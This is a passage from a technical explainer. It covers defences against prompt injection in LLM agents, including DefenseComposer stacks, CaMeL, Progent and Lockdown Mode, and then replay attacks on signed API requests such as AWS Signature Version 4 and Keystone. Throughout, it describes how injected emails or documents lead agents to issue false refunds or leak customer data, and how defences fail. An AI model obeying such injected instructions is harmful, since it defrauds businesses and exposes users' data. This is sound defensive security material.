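Defences can also interfere with each other. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences on AgentDojo in 66 configurations, one of which had no defence. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and gave each configuration 40 harmless runs and 240 runs under fixed attacks. For three stacks, they then wrote attacks tailored to all the defences in the stack and their order, and ran 100 against each.

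| Stack | Harmless tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14% to 44% |
| Delimiters and a tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Action check and a cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Spotlighting, two cleaners and an action check | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The tool filter limits which tools the model can use for a task, and the action check compares each proposed tool call with the user's request. The range in the first row comes from running the three sets of tailored attacks on an undefended agent.

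The four-defence stack stopped every fixed attack, but it completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, so much of its apparent security came from the agent being barely able to do anything. Under tailored attacks, it did no better than the light pair.

The DefenseComposer team attributed 30 of the stack's 38 failures on harmless tasks to interactions between defences. In one case, spotlighting added its marker to a file number, so the agent asked for a file that did not exist. In another, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a document. The cleaner normally skipped such short text, but spotlighting had made the title longer, so the cleaner removed "Help" as a command and the agent wrote only "me". Running the cleaner before spotlighting prevented this error. Preserving information about where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the four-defence stack's completion rate from 5%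 to 35%, and the success rate of fixed attacks stayed at zero.

The type of defence in a stack mattered more than the number of defences. Attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on average against pairs that only changed or filtered text, and 1.7% against pairs that added a limit or check on tool calls. The team also let a model revise its attacks, with at most five attempts per task, and it got past each of the three stacks at least once. Many of these attacks looked like ordinary task data, such as changed billing details, so a text filter has little to detect.

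### Raising the cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that a measure can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack. In tests without added defences, Deep and colleagues' attacker needed 10 rounds to extract as much as it could from Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, but 300 rounds for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It eventually extracted the secrets from all three models. Deep and colleagues still count Claude's resistance as a benefit because it made extraction take much more effort. At ten attempts per round, an attacker would have to send about 3,000 messages instead of 100, and a shop has a good chance of noticing that many strange emails.

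How many more attempts an attack takes depends on the attacker. If attempts are independent, DefenseComposer's light pair would raise the average number needed for a success from about 8 to 250 for fixed attacks, though the 250 rests on a single success in 240 runs. For attacks tailored to the pair, the success rate fell from 18% to 8%, so the average would rise only from about 6 to 13. The defence is therefore much better at deterring someone who copies an attack from the web than someone who studies the shop's assistant.

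An attacker may also have to make the effort only once. Rahman and Kim found that writing an effective page from scratch was hard: 13 new framings failed in all 130 trials. But once they had one that worked on GPT-4o, trying three rewordings of it gave about a 96% chance of success. An attacker who can practise on a similar assistant could do most of the work without emailing the shop. That would hardly be worthwhile for one $40 refund, but it could be if the same text worked on hundreds of shops.

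## Defences that limit what a hijacked model can do

Marking, filtering and training all aim to stop the model from following injected instructions. A developer can instead assume that some instructions will get through, and use ordinary code outside the model to limit the damage. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can reliably meet this standard. Their designs are for agents with a narrower job, such as the shop's assistant.

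### Permissions and outward connections

Least privilege is an old security rule that gives each program only the permissions its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than the person using it, and less where possible. In their example of a furniture retailer's chatbot, a customer might talk the model into returning someone else's order. The retailer can prevent this by making customers log in before any such action, or by having its code block access to other customers' data for the whole session. The rule also applies to tools. A standard command for finding files can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool without that ability.

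The shop could rewrite its refund function to read the price from the order record, pay only the card used for the order, and stop at $200 a day. An attacker without an order would then gain nothing, and the shop could lose at most $200 a day, however persuasive the email. A customer whose lamp arrived intact could still claim a $40 refund, because the code can't check whether the lamp is broken.

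Data theft needs a different limit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, called the outward channel by far the easiest of the three conditions in the "lethal trifecta" to restrict without making the application much less useful. The shop's code could send replies only to the email address on the order, remove links and images from them, and fetch web pages only from the courier's site. An attacker who has bought something could still receive other customers' data at the address on their own order, so the code should also restrict the assistant to the sender's own orders while it handles that person's email.

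### Asking a person first

The shop could also have a staff member approve each refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a vigilant user would catch many attacks on an email assistant, such as a message to the wrong recipient. Reviewing a message is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reviewer would miss some attacks, such as one that hides stolen data in characters the screen doesn't display. A hijacked coding agent could add a line of code that needs a malicious package instead of asking to download it, and the user might install the package when the program fails to run.

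People also get tired of approving things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, citing research on mental fatigue and on privacy notifications in apps. That research gives good reason to expect the problem, but it doesn't measure how often people wrongly approve an agent's actions. If a staff member reviews 50 refund requests a day and one in 1,000 is false, a false one would come up about every 20 working days, after nearly a thousand correct approvals.

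The shop should probably ask less often, perhaps only for refunds above $100. The request should show the order record and the original email rather than a summary written by the assistant, because the email that hijacked the assistant could also have shaped the summary.

### Separating reading from acting

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, so the privileged model can give an instruction such as "show the user the email summary" without seeing the summary.

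Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this among six design patterns. The table describes how each one works and what an attacker can still do.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
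| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to models without any | Change the values that the program handles |
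| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

An action selector would suit a cautious shop. The model could sort each email into "send the returns form", "send the tracking link" or "pass to staff", and a hostile email could at worst make it choose the wrong one. But this assistant could not issue refunds, and it would badly handle any request that the developer had not foreseen. The other patterns allow more actions in exchange for weaker protection, but they still restrict the model. An agent that plans its database queries in advance, for instance, can't look at the results and decide that it needs another query.

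Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning actions in advance will barely limit an email assistant's usefulness, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger's email says. Refunds are partly an exception, since the shop owes one only if the customer's complaint is true. The researchers base their argument on ten worked designs, not attack tests, so evidence of how well these ideas perform has to come from systems that implement them.

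### How CaMeL handles a refund

The best-known of these systems is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It fixes a weakness in Willison's two-model design. Suppose the privileged model asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in meeting notes, then sends a document to that address. An instruction planted in the notes can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison acknowledged the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) and called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't depend on adding more AI.

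CaMeL applies the "code, then execute" pattern and keeps a record of where every value came from. Suppose that a staff member tells the shop's assistant to refund order 1182 if the customer's email reports a broken lamp. The planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
email  = get_email(order=1182)
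broken = ask_reader("Does this report a broken lamp?", email, YesNo)
price  = get_order(1182).price
if broken:
    refund(order=1182, amount=price)
```

The rest happens outside the planning model:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
2. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and must return an answer of the declared type. Here that is yes or no.
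3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so "broken" carries the email's tag.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe this as a Python function that takes the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

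The shop's policy might require the order number and the amount to come from the staff member's request or the order record, as they do in this program. An email with an instruction to refund $4,000 to a different customer would not change either argument, because the second model can only answer yes or no.

The refund still depends on what the email says. CaMeL also tracks which values a condition depends on, so the shop could choose a stricter policy that denies any refund conditional on an email, or sends it to a staff member. That policy would stop a false claim about the lamp, but it would also hold up every honest claim. The choice would be harder if the staff member had only said "deal with this email", because the program would have to get the order number from the email. The number would then carry the email's tag, and so would the price the program looked up with it.

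### What the guarantee costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL effectively solved the AgentDojo benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains the two injections scored as successful in that evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

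Other teams have since confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it makes the agent much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent choose its next step as it goes, completed 59.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and sorted the 144 pairs of task and injection into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of recent transactions. A plan written in advance should stop these attacks without any further check. In the other 47, the plan already contains the call the attacker wants, and the injection only has to change a value in it.

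Attacks in the group of 47 succeeded in 138 of 141 runs on one model when CaMeL's policy checks were off. Turning the checks on stopped every attack from changing values, but CaMeL then completed only about half as many harmless tasks.

The results of reruns depend on the adapter, the model and the policies that each team wrote, so they don't show a fixed loss of usefulness from the design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the original CaMeL's loss as comparatively modest. They tested an extended version on five models and found that the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable. Writing a correct program for an unfamiliar task is hard, and stronger models do it better.

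CaMeL also costs more to run. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a desktop computer, where a plan has to cover every screen that might appear. A set of 17 tasks cost $5.40 in model fees, or $11.57 with an added consistency check. The planning model wrote about three times as many tokens as all the screen-reading models combined.

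### Work that builds on CaMeL

CaMeL checks a tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that is bound to break a policy may run for a long time first. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules against that map. A rule for the shop might be:

AG( refund ⇒ ¬ amount_tainted )

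AG means "at every step of every path", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The rule forbids any path on which the shop pays a refund whose amount came from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT can also require something to happen eventually, such as a reply to the customer after each refund, which CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it and the planning model tries again. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

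Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap in systems where one agent gives work to another. They used CaMeL to protect each of three agents, a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, but left the security policies empty. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction, but neither the database agent nor the coordinator changed its plan. The coordinator then put the summary into its written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

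Their fix sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent but no separate channels, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, but an attack designed to exploit it succeeded.

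### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls before they run, without changing the agent's design. Its rules each name a tool and set conditions on the tool's arguments. By default, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For the broken lamp, the first rules might allow the assistant to read the email, then look up and refund order 1182. After the look-up, the model could propose limiting the refund to $40. But an injected email might lead the same model to propose refunding a second order.

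Progent tells these proposals apart by logic. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed everything that the new one allows. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this decision without using a language model. Progent applies narrowings automatically. The $40 limit is one. The refund on a second order is an expansion, and expansions need approval, so the assistant's permissions can only shrink unless someone agrees to extend them.

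On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing usefulness. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, which should limit reviewer fatigue, though the 0% result is evidence only about attentive reviewers. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools with names and descriptions close to those of genuine ones, and Shi and colleagues doubted that a person could have told them apart.

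*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool result could lead it to relax its own rules. The approval step addresses this only if the approver refuses bad expansions.

Progent did far worse in the task-tampering tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the planted text changes a value in a call that the task requires. The table shows averages over five models for Progent, CaMeL and ARGUS, a defence that releases an action only if the user's request or apparently normal evidence supports it.

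| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent blocked 5 of the 64 harmful calls made by GLM-5 and 3 of the 52 made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models examined more closely. The calls used the right tool with the wrong amount or recipient. The agent had to find the correct value during the task, so the rules seldom excluded the wrong one. This is compatible with the 1.0% result on AgentDojo, because many of AgentDojo's injections ask for something unrelated to the user's task, and tool rules stop that kind of attack best.

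CaMeL's 1.3% should also be interpreted with caution. Zhang and colleagues wrote policies that required an amount or recipient to come from a trusted field, and the agent then failed nearly 87% of its harmless tasks. The low figure may partly reflect how rarely the agent completed any refund, legitimate or false.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT makes the same trade-off in a simpler way. It restricts ChatGPT's outward connections with fixed rules, so no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on February 13 for business, education and healthcare plans, and the company began extending it to personal accounts on June 4.

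In ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, web browsing uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also disables Deep Research and agent mode, prevents ChatGPT from downloading files, and may stop it from showing images in ordinary answers. These limits correspond to methods used in known attacks. ShadowLeak needed Deep Research to visit an address containing stolen data, and EchoLeak, an attack on a Microsoft product, used an image to send stolen data out.

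Connected apps are harder to restrict. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change something in them, where these conflict with its protections. Some work in company workspaces depends on apps, so Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable all of them there. Administrators choose which actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them not to enable actions in a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own internet setting with a list of permitted domains. That setting carries an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI puts on features whose risks the industry has not yet fully addressed.

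OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Willison welcomed the mode but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against a determined data thief. The shop could copy the approach to protect its customers' data, but this wouldn't prevent false refunds.

### What gets past these limits

Limiting tool calls doesn't stop the assistant from putting a false statement in a field it is allowed to fill. CaMeL's tags record where an amount came from, not whether it is right. If the shop's policy accepts amounts from the order record and a supplier can edit that record, a wrong price passes every check. Shopping agents have the same weakness. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) switched an agent to a more expensive product with a single factual claim in a listing, and the purchase passed all the payment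 protocol's checks.

These defences also do not ensure that an answer is true. OpenAI warns that, even in Lockdown Mode, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Progent checks tool calls but not the text that the user reads. If a staff member asks the shop's assistant whether a customer is owed a refund, an injected "yes" may lead the staff member to pay it by hand. In the two-model design, the quarantined model may also draft a reply, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the draft could contain stolen data or a new injection for whoever receives it.

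Every guarantee here also depends on someone writing the right policy. Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations that users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, still finds Amazon's permission system hard to work out and is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about such rules. The code that enforces a policy can also contain errors. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's tracking could miss information revealed by a step that the program skipped. They built their own agent on a system whose tracking they had proved sound with computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

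Both of those runs used the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan for such a task has to depend on what the agent reads. The agent could block the attack by refusing to act on any untrusted file, but it would then also fail the task when the file was genuine. CaMeL had trouble with a similar request, to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file specified. With the policy checks off, injections succeeded in two of these runs, even though they needed calls that an ordinary plan would not contain. A staff member who tells the shop's assistant to "do whatever this customer asks" gives it the same kind of task.

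## How a signed request is replayed and how servers detect it

The shop can make its refund function check the order record, pay only the original card and stop at $200 a day. These checks don't limit a replay, because the attacker sends a copy of a finished request straight to the payment service, bypassing the shop's code. The payment service therefore has to detect the copy.

### One request, five refunds

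At 10:00 the shop's code signs a request to refund $40 on order 1182. The same key and message always give the same HMAC tag, so a fifth copy of the request passes the payment service's check just as the first did. The same limitation applies to public-key signatures and to any signed message that a receiver might act on twice, such as an agent's payment mandate.

Suppose someone with a copy of the request sends it four more times over the next 20 minutes. If the payment service checks only the tag, it accepts all five requests and pays $200 on a debt of $40. The money goes to the customer's card each time, so a dishonest customer has the most to gain, though someone who only wanted to harm the shop could also do it.

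A rule against refunding more than the customer paid would stop the second payment if the lamp was the whole order. But if the customer had also bought $160 of other goods, all five payments would fit within the order's total.

The hard part for the attacker is getting a copy of the signed request, since TLS encrypts it on the network. The internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) notes that a request may cross several TLS connections on its way. For example, a company's gateway might decrypt the request and forward it over a new connection, and anyone who can read traffic inside that gateway can copy it.

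### How AWS signs a request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses signed requests on a very large scale, including for calls to the language models it hosts on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, developers can authenticate these calls with a Bedrock API key or with Signature Version 4, AWS's own signing method.

Signature Version 4 has four steps, which AWS sets out for developers who write their own signing code. The sender starts with a canonical request, which is the request written in a fixed layout. It consists of these parts, separated by line breaks:

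- the method, such as GET or POST
- the path
- the query string, with its parameters in alphabetical order
- the headers that the sender wants to sign
- a list of those headers' names
- a SHA-256 hash of the body

The fixed layout matters because the sender and AWS have to hash exactly the same bytes. The sender therefore puts header names in lowercase and removes extra spaces.

The second step produces a short text called the string to sign. It contains the name of the algorithm, the date and time, a scope, and a hash of the canonical request. The scope limits the signature to one day, one region and one service, as in `20220830/us-east-1/ec2/aws4_request`.

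In the third step, the sender derives a signing key from its long-term secret key. This takes four rounds of HMAC, each of which uses the previous result as its key:

```
DateKey    = HMAC("AWS4" + SecretKey, date)
RegionKey  = HMAC(DateKey, region)
ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, service)
SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")
```

The last step computes the signature, which the sender adds to the request in a header or in the web address:

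```
Signature  = HMAC(SigningKey, StringToSign)
```

AWS then repeats the calculation on the request it receives and compares the signatures, which exposes any change to a signed part. Using a derived key also limits the damage from theft, because someone who steals the signing key but not the secret key behind it can sign requests for only one service, in one region, on one day.

Neither property stops an attacker from resending an exact copy, because that requires no changes and no key. AWS relies on the date, which it says helps prevent others from intercepting a request and resubmitting it later. The method has no nonce and its timestamps are in whole seconds, so two identical requests signed in the same second have the same signature. A server that detected replays by remembering signatures would therefore sometimes reject a genuine request.

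### Replaying requests to AWS

In 2020, Huynh and Kerssens, two students at the University of Amsterdam, tested how much protection the date gives. For their paper *Security Evaluation on Amazon Web Services' REST API Authentication Protocol*, they passed their own requests through a proxy, a program between the sender and the server, and resent them from there unchanged. This put them in the position of an attacker who had already got past TLS. They practised on their own server, which ran an open-source imitation of Signature Version 4, before trying the AWS services IAM, which manages users and permissions, and S3, which stores files.

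On each service they tried requests that read data, such as fetching a file, and requests that write it, such as uploading one. They sent each request twice within ten seconds, and then once a minute to find out when AWS started rejecting it.

AWS processed both kinds of repeated request. Requests to IAM worked for 15 minutes after signing, and requests to S3 could work for longer because S3 lets the sender set an expiry time when the signature is in the URL. Replaying a read request could give an attacker a private file, and replaying an upload many times could increase the owner's bill. The students could not change any signed part of a request, but S3 also lets a sender leave the body unsigned, and the students could change an unsigned body without invalidating the signature.

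Huynh and Kerssens did not attack TLS, which an attacker on the network would normally have to break before capturing a request. Recorded TLS traffic also can't simply be sent again. IAM accepted only encrypted connections, but S3 still accepted unencrypted ones at the time, so a real attacker could have captured some S3 requests on the network. Huynh and Kerssens concluded that Signature Version 4 is secure in practice as long as the sender uses HTTPS. This conclusion is reasonable for an attacker who can only watch the network, but it doesn't cover someone who copies the request from a log after decryption.

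### How long a copy stays valid

The time limit varies between AWS services. According to AWS's *Amazon Signature Version 4 for API requests*, a request must arrive within five minutes of its timestamp "in most cases". S3 allows 15 minutes, or up to seven days for a presigned link, which is a web address with the signature built in.

| Type of request | Time limit |
|---|---|
| AWS services in most cases | 5 minutes |
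| S3, ordinary signed request | 15 minutes |
| S3, presigned link | Up to 7 days |
| IAM, as measured in 2020 | 15 minutes |

The IAM result is three times the general limit. IAM may be one of the exceptions, or AWS may have changed the limit since the test, so a developer who needs to know how long a captured request would work should test the particular service. If the general rule applies to Bedrock, a copied call to a model would work for five minutes, and each copy could run the model again at the customer's expense.

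The seven-day limit is less of a concern than it may seem, because a presigned link lets someone without an AWS account download a file, and they may need to do so more than once. Repeating a request does harm only when the sender meant it to take effect once, as with a refund.

A shorter limit would leave attackers less time, but it would also reject more legitimate requests. Computers' clocks differ, and AWS refuses requests with timestamps in the future as well as old ones. Delays can also make a legitimate request expire. AWS's *How do I resolve the "Signature expired" error* describes one such delay with Lambda, a service that runs customers' code. The sender's software signs each request, then puts it in a queue if all its connections (50 by default in one version) are busy. A request that waits in the queue for more than five minutes has expired by the time it reaches AWS. One developer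 posted an error message about a request signed at 17:38:53. AWS checked it at 17:46:13 and refused it, because the oldest timestamp it would accept by then was 17:41:13.

### Keystone's unchecked timestamp

A timestamp is useful only if the server compares it with the current time. Keystone, the identity service of the open-source cloud software OpenStack, did not do so until 2020. It accepted AWS-style signed requests and returned a token that lets its holder use the rest of the cloud. The signature covered the timestamp, so nobody could alter it, but according to OpenStack's *Check timestamp of signed EC2 token request*, Keystone never checked how old it was, so a signed request stayed valid indefinitely. OpenStack's security advisory, *OSSA-2020-003* (2020), warned that an attacker who captured one could use it to obtain new tokens without limit.

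Keystone's own tests had not caught the flaw. One of them signed a request with a timestamp from January 2007 and passed only if Keystone accepted it. Backman and colleagues recommend testing a server with bad signatures as well as good ones, because a good signature gets a normal response whether or not the server checks it. The same advice applied to timestamps would have helped here, because a test with a recent timestamp passes even if the server ignores it.

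In *Keystone doesn't check signature TTL of the EC2 credential auth method*, kay, who reported the flaw, agreed with OpenStack's developers that capturing a request would be difficult, because an attacker would have to intercept the traffic or the victim would have to share a screen showing a debug log. The developers rated the flaw as medium in importance and finished the fix in public.

Keystone's 2020 patch rejects requests more than 15 minutes old by default, as S3 does, and administrators can change Keystone's limit. The patch has no nonce check, so a copy sent within the limit still passes. It also skips the time check when a request has no timestamp, on the assumption that the sender left it out on purpose.

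### What the signature has to cover

Backman and colleagues' standard lets the sender choose which parts of a web request to sign. This is useful because gateways and other software often change headers along the way, which would invalidate a signature that covers them. But an attacker can also change any unsigned part without invalidating the signature.

If the shop signed only the method and path of its refund request, an attacker with a copy could keep the signature and replace the body with one requesting $4,000. If a signature covered no part of the message, an attacker could attach it to any message. Backman and colleagues advise signing as much of the message as possible and say the server should trust only the signed parts.

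The body needs particular care because the standard has no way to sign it directly. The sender hashes the body, puts the digest in a header called Content-Digest, and signs that header. The payment service then has to make two checks:

1. The signature must match the signed parts, including the Content-Digest header.
2. The digest in that header must match the body that actually arrived.

If the service makes only the first check, an attacker can replace the body and leave the header unchanged. The signature still matches, because the header still contains the digest of the original $40 request.

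A signature should also be tied to its destination. In November 2025, OpenStack's *OSSA-2025-002* (2025) disclosed another flaw in Keystone. An attacker could take a valid AWS signature, for example from a presigned S3 link, and send it to either of two Keystone addresses that verify such signatures. Keystone could then give the attacker the authorisation of the user who had made the signature. The flaw affected installations where outsiders could reach those addresses.

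Someone might share a presigned link to let a colleague download one file, and the flaw turned that link into much wider access. A time limit doesn't prevent this, since the link may be only a minute old. Making each signature work only once wouldn't suit these links either, because they are meant to be reusable. The receiver has to check what the signature was for. AWS does part of this by rejecting a request if the service in the scope doesn't match the one in the address.

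### Timestamps, nonces and challenges

Once the signature covers the right parts, the server still needs a freshness check, a test that the message is recent and that the server has not accepted it before. Backman and colleagues' standard provides three values for this, which the sender can include with the signature:

- `created` is the time when the sender made the signature. The standard recommends including it.
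- `expires` is the time after which the sender no longer vouches for the signature. The server can set an earlier limit of its own.
- `nonce` is a random value that the sender uses for only one signature.

The signature always covers these values, so an attacker can't give an old request a new timestamp or nonce. But the standard leaves each application to decide how old a signature may be and whether to reject a repeated nonce. Putting a nonce in every refund request wouldn't protect the shop if the payment service never checked for repeats.

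A timestamp check doesn't require the server to store anything, but it accepts any number of copies until the timestamp expires. An attacker who sent ten copies a second for five minutes would get 3,000 refunds, or $120,000. A nonce check catches every copy, but on its own it requires the server to store every nonce forever. Using both solves the problem, because the server can safely delete a nonce once the request's timestamp expires.

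A server can also choose the nonce itself, a method called a challenge. In the standard, the server sends the client a new nonce in the Accept-Signature header and requests a signature that includes it. Someone who has only an old request can't produce that signature without the key. A challenge doesn't depend on the client's clock, but it adds an exchange of messages before each refund. The server must also accept only one answer to each challenge, or an attacker could copy the client's answer and replay it.

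### A 300-second window

Suppose the payment service accepts a request up to 300 seconds after its timestamp, and each request includes a nonce. The table shows how three versions of the service handle the shop's original request and the four copies.

| Time since signing | Signature check only | With a timestamp check | With timestamp and nonce checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (the original) | Pays $40 | Pays $40 | Pays $40 |
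| 20 seconds | Pays $40 | Pays $40 | Rejects |
| 140 seconds | Pays $40 | Pays $40 | Rejects |
| 290 seconds | Pays $40 | Pays $40 | Rejects |
| 1,200 seconds | Pays $40 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Total paid | $200 | $160 | $40 |

The copy sent after 140 seconds passes the timestamp check, because 140 is less than 300. It fails the nonce check, because the service stored that nonce when it accepted the original. By 1,200 seconds the service may have deleted the nonce, but the timestamp is too old.

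The number of nonces that the service has to hold depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one stays acceptable. If r is the number of requests per second and W is the window in seconds, the service holds about

r × W

nonces at a time. At 200 requests a second, that is 200 × 300, or 60,000.

Fast clocks can double this. Suppose that the service tolerates timestamps up to 300 seconds in the future, so that it doesn't turn away clients whose clocks run ahead. A request with a timestamp 300 seconds ahead stays acceptable for 600 seconds after it arrives: 300 until the service's clock reaches the timestamp, and 300 more until the window closes. With F for the largest error that the service tolerates in this direction, the maximum is

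r × ( W + F )

or 200 × 600 = 120,000 nonces, which it would reach if every client's clock were that fast. The service should therefore count the 300 seconds from the timestamp when it decides to delete a nonce. If it counted from the time of arrival, it would forget a fast client's nonce while a copy of the request could still pass the timestamp check.

At 100 bytes for each nonce and its details, 120,000 nonces take up only 12 megabytes. A service that receives a million requests a second would have to store 300 million nonces for a five-minute window, which may be one reason why a company the size of AWS relies on timestamps.

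The nonces also have to be long enough to make accidental matches rare. If clients chose random 32-bit nonces, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, a new nonce would match one of the 60,000 in storage about once in 72,000 requests. At 200 requests a second, the service would reject a genuine request about every six minutes. With 128 bits, an accidental match would practically never happen.

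### Checking and storing in one step

A service can have all of these checks and still pay twice if two copies arrive at almost the same moment. Large services run on several servers at once, so each copy may go to a different one. If looking up a nonce and storing it are separate steps, the two servers can interleave them:

| Order | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for the nonce and doesn't find it | |
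| 2 | | Looks for the nonce and doesn't find it |
| 3 | Stores the nonce and pays $40 | |
| 4 | | Stores the nonce and pays $40 |

Each server followed the rule correctly, but server B checked before server A had stored anything. Faster servers would shorten the time between checking and storing but not eliminate it, and an attacker can send many pairs of copies until both copies in one pair are accepted.

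The solution is to make the check and the storage atomic, which means that no other operation can come between them. The server sends the nonce store a single command to add the nonce if it is not already there and report whether it was added. When two servers send that command for the same nonce, the store reports success only to the server whose command it handles first. Many databases can do this with a rule that no two rows may contain the same value. All the servers have to use the same store, since a server with its own list would accept a copy of a request that another server had already accepted.

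The service should verify the signature before it stores the nonce, or anyone could fill its storage with made-up nonces. It should also record the nonce and the refund together, so that both take effect or neither does. If it stored the nonce and then crashed before paying, it would reject the shop's retry, and the customer would never get the $40.

If the shop receives no reply to the first request, it can't tell whether the payment went through, so it may also resend the refund with a new nonce and signature. The new request passes every freshness check because it is a new message. To avoid paying twice, the service needs an identifier for the refund itself that stays the same across attempts.

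## Replay risks in model keys, webhooks and retried calls

The shop's code exchanges messages with its model provider as well as with the payment service, and many of those messages are unsigned. A call to OpenAI contains a bearer key, so a thief who copies the call can use the key to make new ones and has little reason to replay the original. Replay is a separate problem when a signature replaces the key, when the provider sends messages to the shop, and when the assistant repeats its own requests.

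### Copying a key or copying a request

Amazon Bedrock accepts both signed requests and API keys, so the two methods can be compared directly. One of its two types of key, the long-term key, belongs to an AWS user account. The developer can give it an expiry date or let it last forever, and if they create it from the command line without choosing a lifetime, it never expires. AWS recommends long-term keys only for trying Bedrock out.

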